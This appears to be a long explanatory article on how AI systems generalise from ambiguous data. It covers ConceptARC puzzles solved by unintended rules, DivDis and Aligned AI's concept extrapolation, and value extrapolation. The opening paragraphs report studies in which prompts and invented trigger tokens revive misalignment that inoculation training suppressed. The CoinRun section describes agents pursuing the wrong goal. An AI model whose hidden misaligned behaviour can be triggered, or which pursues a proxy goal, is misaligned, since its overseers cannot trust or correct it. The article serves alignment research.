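Later papers report similar results. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt revives the suppressed behaviour more strongly when it produces internal activations closer to those from the inoculation instruction. This similarity was a better predictor than comparisons of the text alone. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) replaced the ordinary description with an invented marker, a "quarantine" token. Prompts with the marker still raised misalignment, often even when they stated that the marker did not apply. Synonyms for the marker often had the same effect, although the invented word itself has no everyday uses that could trigger the behaviour by accident.

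Inoculation prompting may work better in the conditions where developers use it. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used it in reinforcement learning, where a model presumably learns from its own answers and the training data include its reasoning. They imitated part of this by training GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 wrote the answers itself, the exact inoculation instruction produced misalignment 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when another model wrote them. Similar or opposite instructions produced none when GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including reasoning in the training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

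## ConceptARC: correct answers reached by unintended rules

Gopher's needless questions and the misjudged bets were visible mistakes. But an unintended rule can also give the right answer, as it always does when every rule that fits the examples gives the same answer to the query. A test that only counts right answers won't detect the unintended rule. The best-studied examples come from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019.

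An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. One unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and each cell has one of ten values. People see these values as colours, while language models usually receive them as digits from 0 to 9, which are assigned to the colours arbitrarily.

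### The middle colour

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle in which each input is a row of coloured cells and each output is a single cell. One person's rule was to output the colour in the middle of the row. Claude Sonnet 4's rule was to find the colours that occur least often, sort them by number and return the second-lowest, or the only one if there is just one. Claude's rule fit the demonstrations and gave the correct output. The made-up rows below show how the two rules can agree and where they give different outputs.

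| Row | Middle colour | Claude's rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 5 2 5 5 | 2 | 2 | demonstration |
| 1 4 7 | 4 | 4 | demonstration |
| 3 6 8 | 6 | 6 | non-discriminating query |
| 6 3 8 | 3 | 6 | discriminating query |

Someone looking at the last row would see magenta, green and cyan, and couldn't apply Claude's rule without knowing how the colors are numbered. As with "grue", how natural a rule seems depends on the vocabulary used to state it. Chollet dealt with this in ARC by specifying that solvers should think in terms of objects, numbers and basic geometry, and prefer simple combinations of these to complicated ones. Other rules may fit the demonstrations, but the intended rule is the one a person with those preferences would choose.

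### Correct grids and the rules behind them

*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a set of puzzles organised around 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles and each puzzle has three test grids, making 480 test grids in all. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) tested GPT-4 on these puzzles and found that it was still well behind people.

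Beger and colleagues tested three newer models that reason before they answer: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had one attempt per test grid and had to return its rule along with the output grid. The models received the puzzles as text or images, and in some runs could use Python. For comparison, the team used unpublished answers from the people in the 2023 study, who had worked from images. These are the percentages of correct grids, with the models at medium reasoning effort.

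| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| People | | | 73% | |

Given the tasks as text, o3 scored slightly higher than people given them as images. Claude scored 60.2%, or 72.5% if correct grids in the wrong format are counted.

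The team then sorted the stated rules into three groups. An intended rule uses the concept the puzzle's designers had in mind. An unintended rule fits the demonstrations without capturing that concept, and a wrong rule doesn't fit the demonstrations. The next table covers only the correct grids from the runs with Python.

| Solver | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Wrong rule | Missing or unclear |
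|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| o3, images | 70.0% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 57.6% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 78.6% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| People, images | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is uncertain because the team could not classify nearly a fifth of people's rules. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's, but that is an extreme assumption. Excluding the unclassified rules gives about 9%.

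The comparison between people and models is also confounded by input format, because people saw colours while the models in the text runs saw digits, which make rules like Claude's possible. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people given digits would take the same shortcuts. The share for o3 was still 30% with images, so digits may not be the whole explanation, but o3 may have used Python to convert the images back into numbers. The image results for Claude and Gemini are based on only about 33 and 28 correct grids.

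In the text runs with Python, o3 stated an unintended rule for about 29% of the test grids, and its output was still correct in about 55% of those cases. When Gemini and Claude stated unintended rules, their outputs were correct about 54% and 36% of the time, respectively. These figures come from combining the published percentages. For o3 and Gemini, an incorrect output therefore revealed an unintended rule slightly less than half the time. In one such case, the puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to remove the two smallest shapes, with ties broken by colour number, which fit the demonstrations but gave the wrong output.

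With images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the test grids but got only 29.2% of the grids right, and Gemini stated it for 23.5% but got only 5.8% right. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Like GPT-3 with the reversed sentence, they seem to have failed to carry out a rule, so their low scores are poor evidence that they preferred a different one.

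### Who decided which rules were intended

One member of the team classified each rule, using the designers' own rules as a reference, and a second member reviewed the decision. The team discussed disagreements until they reached consensus. To check the reliability of these classifications, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. Pairs of annotators agreed 84.8% of the time on average, and Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, averaged 0.70. This agreement is high enough to trust the large gap between o3 and people, but not small differences between models.

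In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini's rule was to erase a magenta cell if it touched a black area that extended to the edge of the grid. This is close to a definition of being outside something, but the team counted the rule as unintended because it relies on connections between neighbouring cells. The distinction matters for larger objects. If a solid three-by-three magenta block lay outside the container, Gemini's rule would erase the eight outer cells and leave the centre, which touches only magenta. Someone thinking about whole objects would presumably erase the entire block.

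### Whether a stated rule is the rule the model used

Because a model could find its answer in one way and describe another, Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule matched the model's own output grid, correct or not. In the text runs with Python, the rule matched for 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's. The rates with images were similar.

The check can't help when the query is non-discriminating. If Claude had sorted the rare colours by number but reported that it took the middle one, its output would have matched both descriptions. Incorrect grids are better evidence, because a wrong grid is unlikely to match an unusual rule by accident. About a quarter of o3's grids were wrong. Even if every grid that didn't match its stated rule was also wrong, roughly nine in ten of the wrong grids still matched. This is fairly strong evidence that o3's stated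 rules usually described what it did on these puzzles. The same may not be true of other tasks, since Zheng and colleagues found that right answers in MiniSCAN often came after a wrong statement of the pattern.

A stated rule also describes only one answer. When the team ran each model three times on 48 test grids, the rule fell into the same group in all three runs only 54 to 56% of the time, though each group's overall share was stable. Claude might well give the intended rule for the middle-colour puzzle on another attempt.

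In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) asked five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to write the rule as a Python program. A program leaves no doubt about which rule produced its outputs, since anyone can run it. They then compared the program with the same model's answers on three other tasks, which were to judge whether new pairs of grids followed the rule, create a valid pair, and work backwards from an output to a possible input.

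On the public ARC puzzles, when the program worked on all of a puzzle's examples, its output matched the other answer 99.1% of the time if that answer was correct, but only 21.1% of the time if it was incorrect. Beger, Yi and Mitchell conclude that models often contradict a rule they have stated correctly.

Much of this contrast is automatic, however, because a program that implements the intended rule exactly must agree with every correct answer and disagree with every incorrect one. The 21.1% is more informative. In those cases the program passed every example but differed from the intended rule on the new grids, and the model's other answer differed in the same way, so the model had apparently followed the same unintended rule twice. The contradictions are harder to interpret. Each question began a new conversation, so a model may have inferred a different rule the second time rather than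 ignored one it had already inferred.

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activations after showing them a puzzle's examples. In Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, puzzles that required the same kind of operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, tended to produce similar activations. A puzzle's activations were closer to those of a puzzle with the same operation than to those of one with a different operation in up to 73.4% of comparisons; chance would give 50%. The researchers did not test whether the model relies on these representations, and their method may not distinguish two rules that apply the same operation to different objects.

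### Two attempts and scores near the ceiling

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC competitions, gives solvers two attempts at each test grid. ARC Prize (2025) explains that some puzzles are deliberately ambiguous and need two guesses, and that the second attempt also allows for accidental ambiguity and mistakes in the data. This is hard to reconcile with the standard in *ARC Prize 2025* that an output should be "fully inferable". For ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to the original puzzles, ARC Prize required that at least two of the about nine or ten people who tried each puzzle had solved it within two attempts.

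A second attempt is fairer to solvers, but it makes the score less informative about which rules they use. Suppose a solver gives equal weight to two rules that produce different test grids, and one of them is the intended rule. It would be right half the time with one attempt, but with two it can submit both grids and always succeed without knowing which rule the designers intended.

Scores are now high enough for this to matter. Leading models have nearly saturated the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive environments instead of pairs of grids. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model ran in ARC Prize's Standard harness, software that connects a model to the test and carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's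 *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. The score doesn't show which rules the model relied on.

A model can produce a correct grid and still fail when it has to use the rule in other ways. The three proprietary models in *PotARCin* solved 84 to 89% of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in the usual way. Models then had to give the program and the three other kinds of answer, and repair a faulty pair of grids. Each of the five models passed all five parts on only 21 to 58% of the puzzles. Some of the drop occurs because five tests are harder to pass than one, but on one puzzle GPT-5.4 produced the correct output grid and failed every other part.

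### Building a query on which the rules disagree

A tester can find out which of two stated rules a model follows by using a grid on which the rules give different outputs. Another puzzle that Claude Sonnet 4 answered depends on finding the bottom shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest rectangle that contains them. The bottom shape often has the lowest density because the shapes above it hide some of its cells. Claude's rule worked on the demonstrations and on all three of the puzzle's test grids, so none of them could distinguish it from the intended rule.

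A suitable query would contain a solid red 4×4 square partly covered by a blue five-cell plus sign. Four cells of the plus sign lie on the square, and one lies outside it.

| Shape | Position | Visible cells | Area of rectangle | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | Bottom | 12 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Blue plus sign | Top | 5 | 9 | 0.56 |

The intended rule selects red and the density rule selects blue. The tester would give the model the original demonstrations followed by this grid, and repeat the test several times because models' rules vary between runs. Consistently choosing blue would be strong evidence that the model used the density rule. Consistently choosing red would count against density but would not prove that the model used the intended rule, since "choose the colour with the most visible cells" also selects red. The grid should otherwise resemble the demonstrations, since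 a model might fail on a much larger or stranger grid just because it couldn't process it.

Nobody seems to have built queries this way from the rules that models stated, but Beger and colleagues tried a cruder intervention. They replaced the digits in each puzzle with symbols such as "!" and "?", which have no obvious numerical order. On public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to about 15%. The drop shows that GPT-5.2 depended on the usual encoding, but this is weak evidence that it used numerical shortcuts, because the unfamiliar symbols may simply have been harder for it to process.

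Mondorf and colleagues used more test grids instead of specially chosen ones. They generated 1,600 new puzzles in the style of ConceptARC, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. Qwen3.5-27B, the best of the models they tested, solved at least one test grid in 93.21% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23.17%. Impossible grids probably don't explain most of this gap, because in at least 69% of the puzzles every grid was solved by at least one model. The model may have used unintended rules that worked for only some of the grids, but a model that applied the intended rule and occasionally miscopied a cell would also miss some of the ten. These two explanations are hard to separate because the models did not have to state their rules.

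Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch. With three examples of each puzzle in its training data, it solved all ten test grids in 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, this rose to 58.3%, more than any of the large models managed with three. This suggests that three examples often left the network with a partial or mistaken rule, although it learned by changing its weights rather than from a prompt.

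*PotARCin* comes closest to a deliberate conflict between rules in a task where models judge whether pairs of grids are valid. Some invalid pairs contained mistakes that people had made or designed, and human mistakes often come from applying a related but incorrect rule. On 50 new handmade puzzles, the five models accepted between 47% and 71% of these pairs. When Beger, Yi and Mitchell created errors by removing steps from a program for the correct rule, the models accepted only 0 to 23%. The models therefore found plausible wrong rules much harder to reject. However, some of the supposedly invalid pairs may follow another rule that fits the demonstrations, in which case accepting them was reasonable.

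## Lions, huskies and CoinRun: algorithms for concept extrapolation

A tester must know both rules before building a grid that separates them. Claude stated its density rule, but image classifiers and game-playing agents usually don't state theirs. Aligned AI, the company where Armstrong was working on concept extrapolation in 2022, wanted algorithms that would find the rival rules automatically. According to the summary *What is Aligned AI / Stuart Armstrong working on?*, the company planned to keep a set of all the extrapolations of the reward data that were consistent with training, then pick a safe one.

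The company's first test problem was a set of pictures in which lions always stand in deserts and huskies always stand in snow. The labels fit both "sort by animal" and "sort by background". A good algorithm would produce a classifier for each, so that the candidates would include the one the user meant. Franklin and colleagues describe a more serious case from medicine, in which a classifier seemed to detect collapsed lungs on X-rays but was actually detecting the chest drains that doctors insert to treat the condition.

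In practice, there are far too many consistent extrapolations to keep them all. Armstrong's idea of a natural refactoring would shrink the set, but it needs a measure of simplicity. Diversification methods avoid this problem by looking for a few rules that fit the labelled pictures but give different answers on unlabelled ones.

### Heads that fit the labels and differ elsewhere

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, published a method of this kind called DivDis. A single neural network processes each picture and passes the result to several small output layers, called heads, each of which gives its own answer. Training adjusts the network to reduce

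Σᵢ Fit(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ Balance(fᵢ).

- Fit(fᵢ) is the ordinary classification loss of head i on the labelled pictures.
- I(fᵢ, fⱼ) is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled pictures, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's.
- Balance(fᵢ) measures how far head i's mix of answers on the unlabelled pictures departs from an expected mix, such as half lions and half huskies.

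The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the last two terms. If p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled pictures on which one head answers a and the other answers b, the mutual information in bits is

I = Σ p(a, b) · log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))].

Once the heads have diverged, DivDis ranks the unlabelled pictures by how much the heads' answers differ. A person labels the top few, and the most accurate head is selected. The algorithm thus finds its own discriminating queries. Labelling random pictures also works, but it wastes labels on pictures where the heads agree.

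A person can sometimes choose between the heads without any new labels. In one test, each picture joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck, and either half could be used to predict the label. Heat maps of the areas that influenced each head showed that one used the digit and the other used the vehicle, even on a training picture where they gave the same answer.

### Four unlabelled pictures

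Suppose the unlabelled set has one picture of each combination. The table compares an animal head with four possible partners.

| Unlabelled picture | Copy of the animal head | Background head | Reversed animal head | Head that always answers "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion in desert | lion | lion | husky | lion |
| Husky in snow | husky | husky | lion | lion |
| Lion in snow | lion | husky | husky | lion |
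| Husky in desert | husky | lion | lion | lion |
| Mutual information with the animal head | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |

With the background head, each of the four pairs of answers occurs once, so p(a, b) is ¼. Each head answers "lion" half the time, so p(a) · p(b) is also ¼, and every logarithm is zero. If the second head is instead a copy of the first, only "lion, lion" and "husky, husky" occur, each with probability ½. The sum is ½ log₂ 2 + ½ log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

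Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement, because that would favor the reversed head, which contradicts the animal head on every picture but uses the same feature. Their penalty is the same for the reversed head as for a copy. The head that always answers "lion" incurs no penalty, because its answers give no information about the animal head's answers. For that head, the balance term adds 1 bit before weighting if the expected mix is half and half.

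The labelled data also constrain the heads. A head trained on them will probably call the lion in the desert a lion and the husky in the snow a husky, which leaves four ways to label the lion in the snow and the husky in the desert. Among all pairs of such heads, only the pair that classifies by animal and by background has zero mutual information. The loss therefore picks out the two rules a person would want, even though the training labels don't distinguish animals from backgrounds. If a person then labels the lion in the snow "lion", that label selects the animal head.

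### When the unlabelled pictures contain no conflict

If the four pictures were instead two lions in deserts and two huskies in snow, the animal and background heads would agree on all of them. Their mutual information would be 1 bit, the same as for two identical heads, so training would not favour the second rule over a copy of the first. The penalty would also push the heads towards errors, because they could reduce it only by mislabelling some of the unlabelled pictures.

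Most real collections fall between these extremes. If a share m of the unlabelled pictures is discriminating and the classes are balanced, a perfect animal head and a perfect background head have a mutual information of

I = 1 + m log₂ m + (1 − m) log₂(1 − m).

This penalty is 0 at m = 50%, about 0.12 bits at 30% and about 0.53 bits at 10%. So when only one picture in ten breaks the pattern, the correct pair of rules still gets over half the maximum penalty, and the loss is lower for heads that disagree more often than animals and backgrounds are actually mismatched.

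The method also needs more than one unlabelled example. With a single picture, the mutual information is zero whatever the heads predict, because a correlation can't be measured from one picture. The film and restaurant prompt has only one unlabelled review, the query, so to use DivDis someone would have to collect a batch of others and train the heads on them, which would no longer be in-context learning.

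### How well DivDis finds the second rule

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. In the labelled data, they kept only water birds on water and land birds on land. They then measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background, out of the four possible, that it handled worst.

DivDis with two heads scored 82.4%. Two separately trained networks scored 34.8% as an ordinary ensemble, and 36.0% when the researchers used labels to choose the better one. Labels help little if every candidate has learned the background. On this dataset and a similar one of celebrity faces, DivDis with 4 labels from the new distribution beat two other methods that used 128.

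DivDis did less well in other tests. On the original celebrity dataset, where the labelled data include some exceptions, it scored 55.0% on the worst group. A rival method, JTT, scored 81.1% when tuned with group labels and 40.6% when tuned without them. In another test, each image combined four small pictures, each of which predicted the label. With four heads, DivDis reached 99.4% on the easiest feature, handwritten digits, but only 53.4% on the hardest, vehicles, where guessing would score 50%. With two heads, it did worse on all four features, so a user needs some idea of how many rules to look for.

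### Happy faces and coloured bars

Aligned AI announced a public challenge based on this problem, called HappyFaces, in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has "HAPPY" written across it and every other face has "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling ones marked "HAPPY". An algorithm must produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word.

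The benchmark varies the mix rate, which is the share of conflicting pictures. DivDis worked best near 50%, as the formula for m predicts. Aligned AI reported that its own method, then unpublished, scored 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%. Two copies of a perfect word classifier would average 75%, with 100% on words and 50% on expressions, so a score of 92.5% requires separating the two features.

Readers pointed out weaknesses in the challenge. One suggested sorting the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and using the labels to identify two of them, which would make the task ordinary clustering. Another noticed that an entrant could crop each picture and train one classifier on the face and one on the word. The organisers asked entrants not to do this, since cropping would use their own knowledge of the features. The challenge also tells entrants that there are exactly two features to find,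 and nobody can guarantee that for a system in use.

Armstrong later described a version with coloured bars instead of words. Smiling faces had a red bar beneath them and frowning faces a blue one. Networks learn a bar's colour far more easily than an expression, so an ordinary classifier would probably ignore the face. He reported that the company's Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation (ACE) still separated colour from expression. However, the company ran this demonstration itself, and ACE is proprietary.

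### The coin that moved

CoinRun is a platform game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, must get past lava and monsters, and is rewarded only for reaching a single coin. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues reported that agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end learned to run to the right. When the coin was somewhere else, they ran past it. "Get the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" had earned the same reward on every training level.

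Armstrong and colleagues repeated this experiment in 2023 and tried to solve the problem with ACE. They trained a standard agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in a random place. An agent that runs right will often hit the coin by accident, so they compared it with a baseline that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right.

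The ACE agent went through five stages:

1. It trained on levels with the coin at the right and learned which situations earned a reward.
2. It explored 50 levels with moved coins, mostly by going right, and saved the first 50 steps of each. It received no reward there.
3. ACE compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.
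4. A person looked at a high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the coin.
5. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen candidate as its reward.

A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels on which it got the coin | Percentage points above baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | 0 |
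| Standard | 59.13% | 3.63 |
| Prudent ACE | 65.42% | 9.92 |
| ACE with one human choice | 71.70% | 16.20 |

Armstrong and colleagues call the last result more than a fourfold improvement on the standard agent, because 16.20 is more than four times 3.63. The ACE agent got the coin on an additional 12.57% of the levels and still missed it on 28.30%. The paper doesn't show how many of those misses were deaths and how many were failures to pursue the coin.

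Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent also had extra training on levels with moved coins. A fairer control would have given the standard agent the same 100,000 steps, with a reward for reaching the right-hand end. Extra practice might have helped an agent avoid monsters, but it would not explain the clearest difference between the two. On one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back to get the coin.

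All four scores come from the company itself. The paper doesn't disclose how ACE finds its candidates, so an outsider could not reproduce the result from the paper alone. One of the original CoinRun study's authors told Armstrong and colleagues that their scoring method was reasonable, but that is much weaker support than rerunning the experiment would provide.

### Whether a right extrapolation exists

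The CoinRun experimenters knew that the coin was the goal, but human values have no known correct answer to check against. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pressed Armstrong on this difference in their 2022 interview. Armstrong replied that a unique extrapolation is easiest to get when everyday concepts approximate something simple and underlying, as they often do in physics. Even in physics, the ancient Greek elements of air and fire have no clear modern equivalents, although the prediction that a stone will fall through water still holds.

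Since he sees no such ideal behind human values, he thinks no theory guarantees success, but also that there is no single correct answer an extrapolation must reach to succeed. He considered the move from "all men are created equal" to votes for women a successful extrapolation. He said the same of legal equality, which preserves some of people's conflicting feelings about fairness and leaves out others. If people started again from the same feelings, he said, they might arrive at a different concept.

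These examples show that people can extend a value without disaster. They are weaker evidence that an algorithm could tell a good extension from a bad one, because people today judge the historical outcome by values which that outcome helped to form. Armstrong acknowledged this circularity when he said that the standard for extrapolating well must itself extrapolate.

Filan's main objection concerned features that nobody labelled. For example, the Bitcoin blockchain, a public record of transactions, gets longer almost every day. Everything a person has done might fit both "keep my bank balance high" and "keep it high until the blockchain reaches a certain length, then keep it low". Armstrong agreed that concepts splinter constantly in this sense, but said the number of useful extrapolations does not grow in the same way. He would ignore a sudden reversal unless the person's behaviour contained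 some hint of it.

Filan asked how anyone would program that. Armstrong answered, in part, that strange extrapolations tend to cancel out, because for every one in which a person starts to want the opposite, there is another in which they want the same thing twice as much. Filan objected that the average of wanting something and wanting its opposite is indifference.

A small calculation shows what the cancellation needs. Give the reversed value (−1) and the doubled value (+2) a probability of ε each, and the unchanged value (+1) the rest. The average is

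(1 − 2ε) − ε + 2ε = 1 − ε.

With ε at 5%, the average is 0.95, so little changes. But if reversal is as likely as no change and doubling is impossible, the average is zero. Armstrong's cancellation therefore works only if the prior already gives continuity most of the probability. He accepted that this closely resembles the problem of induction, and named three sources for such a prior: simplicity, though he didn't want to rely on it heavily; the fact that people's other values don't suddenly reverse; and people's own opinions about how their values should change.

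Treating the new feature as irrelevant is reasonable for the blockchain, which almost nobody cares about, but it would be catastrophic for Filan's other example, a new ability to switch off everyone's consciousness. Armstrong said that human judgement clearly separates the two cases. An algorithm would have to acquire that judgement, and unlabelled data alone cannot provide it.

### Acting while several readings remain

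If an AI cannot tell which candidate is right, it might still find an action that is acceptable under all of them. Armstrong suggested adding the logarithms of the candidate rewards. Suppose an AI that learned from videos of happy people is unsure whether to make people happy or to make more such videos. It spends a share s of its resources on people and 1 − s on videos, and each reward is proportional to the spending. The plain sum, s + (1 − s), is 1 however the AI divides its resources, so it could abandon people entirely. The logarithmic version,

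log s + log(1 − s),

is highest at s = ½ and falls without limit as either share approaches zero.

The prudent ACE agent used a plain average, which was adequate because an agent can often pursue both the coin and the right-hand end on the same level. The choice between an average and a logarithmic mixture matters more when candidate goals compete for resources. The logarithmic mixture also depends on how many versions of each goal the algorithm lists. If it lists nine slightly different goals about videos and one about people, the goal about people receives only a tenth of the resources. This kind of caution therefore needs substantially different candidates, which diversification is meant to supply.

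The method fails when the candidate rewards are directly opposed. If one reward is r and the other is 1 − r, the sum of their logarithms is largest at r = ½, where each reward is only half its maximum. Armstrong told AXRP that a goal of making paper clips is easy to combine with one of human flourishing, but one that rewards suffering is not. He described the conservative mixture as a placeholder for a full method.

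A mixture of candidate goals can't protect a goal that was left out of it. Armstrong therefore considered generating the right candidate one of the bigger challenges. He thought most of the problem was solved once an AI was unsure whether its goal was happy people or videos of them. He saw asking a person to choose as a stopgap for systems much less capable than humans.

### From Aligned AI to value generalisation

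By August 2026, Armstrong was proposing a new research programme or company to pursue what he now called value generalisation. *Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) divides the task into three parts. An AI must recognise when its situation is unfamiliar in a way that matters to its values, work out which features should decide the case, and then reach a decision that it can criticise and improve, including with outside feedback. The first part addresses Filan's objection, since a longer blockchain is new but rarely matters to anyone's values. Armstrong doesn't yet explain how an AI would tell which changes matter.

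Armstrong argues that extending values is harder than extending factual concepts. Biologists could discard the idea of a vital force when it stopped being useful, but an AI told to avoid human suffering cannot discard the concept of suffering. He says unlimited observation would eventually settle the factual questions but leave the moral choices open. He also believes that current language models lack humans' ability to generalise strongly and are unlikely to develop it. He thinks the research is more urgent if he is wrong.

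In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman retell an apocryphal story about a military vision system that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. Armstrong reports that ACE separated darkness from tanks in a recreation of the problem. But he concedes in the proposal that a well-trained image model could probably solve it, along with the similar problem of wolves and huskies, because it has seen enough pictures. The same is true of lions in snow. A high score on such a test is evidence of concept extrapolation only if the testers control what the algorithm has already learned.

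Armstrong gives no probability of success. He bases the case for the programme on his judgement that these problems belong together and that it makes sense to tackle them directly. He also expects any success to make AI systems more capable, which is his main reason for preferring a company that could keep its research private. An ethics board would own the intellectual property and could block dangerous uses. Armstrong doubts that this would be enough if employees could take the work elsewhere, so he would also let the board switch the company to making immediate profits from safer by-products. Secrecy might limit misuse, but outsiders would be unable to reproduce the company's results, just as they cannot reproduce ACE's CoinRun scores from the published description.

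## Asking the user which rule was meant

In the CoinRun experiment, one human choice between two candidate rewards was enough to redirect the agent. A language model can get similar help by asking the user a question before it answers. A user who pasted in the sixteen film and restaurant reviews could say in one word whether the labels record sentiment or topic. The user can answer without having noticed the ambiguity, but would have to notice it to write a better instruction or add a demonstration. The model still has to notice the ambiguity itself and find a question whose answer will help.

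### What a question is worth

The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which its answer reduces uncertainty about the rule. Entropy measures that uncertainty in bits:

H = −Σₕ p(h) log₂ p(h).

It is 0 if the model is certain of the rule and 1 if two rules are equally likely. For a question q with possible answers a,

EIG(q) = H(before asking) − Σₐ p(a | q) · H(after answer a).

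Suppose the film reviews in the prompt are also longer than the restaurant reviews. The model assigns a probability of 0.5 to the sentiment rule, 0.3 to the topic rule and 0.2 to the length rule, so its uncertainty is 1.49 bits. It can ask the user to label one more review.

| Review to label | Sentiment (0.5) | Topic (0.3) | Length (0.2) | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, positive, restaurant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |
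| Long, negative, restaurant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.72 bits |
| Long, positive, film | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

For the short restaurant review, there is a 50% chance that the user answers 1, which leaves only sentiment. An answer of 0 leaves topic and length, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.97 bits of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.49 bits, so asking about this review gains 1 bit of information. The long restaurant review only separates length from the other two rules. There is an 80% chance that the answer leaves both sentiment and topic possible, with 0.95 bits of uncertainty, so the gain is only 0.72 bits. All three rules agree on the long film review, so asking about it gains nothing.

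The most informative question about the rule may not improve the model's chance of giving the user the right answer. Suppose the user only wants a label for a long, negative restaurant review. The model would answer 0, with an 80% chance of being right. Asking the 1-bit question first leaves that chance at 80%, because the model would answer 0 whatever the user said. Asking whether length decides the labels provides only 0.72 bits, but it would make the model certain of the right answer.

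### Active task disambiguation

A language model doesn't start with a list of three rules and their probabilities. The method of Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, therefore has the model write its own candidates:

1. The model generates several solutions that satisfy the requirements so far.
2. It generates several possible questions.
3. For each question, it works out the answer that each candidate solution would imply.
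4. It estimates each question's expected information gain and subtracts the cost of asking.
5. It asks the user the question with the highest score.
6. It adds the answer to the requirements and starts again.

The method gives every candidate the same weight, so the best yes-or-no question is the one that splits them most evenly. With twenty candidates, a 10–10 split gives 1 bit of information and a 4–16 split gives 0.72 bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues chose equal weights because a model's own probabilities may reflect what most people want, and a particular user may want something else. They also suspected that models are better at producing solutions than good questions, perhaps because their training text contains few clarifying questions.

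Their first test was a ten-round version of Twenty Questions. GPT-4o-mini played a person thinking of one of 15 animals, and another model asked the questions, using 20 candidate animals and 5 candidate questions in each round. The guessing model then listed ten animals in order of likelihood. It scored 10 if the right animal came first and 0 if the list left it out. These are the average scores after ten questions.

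| How the model chose its question | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one question directly | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrote five and picked one by judgement | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Highest information gain, equal weights | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |
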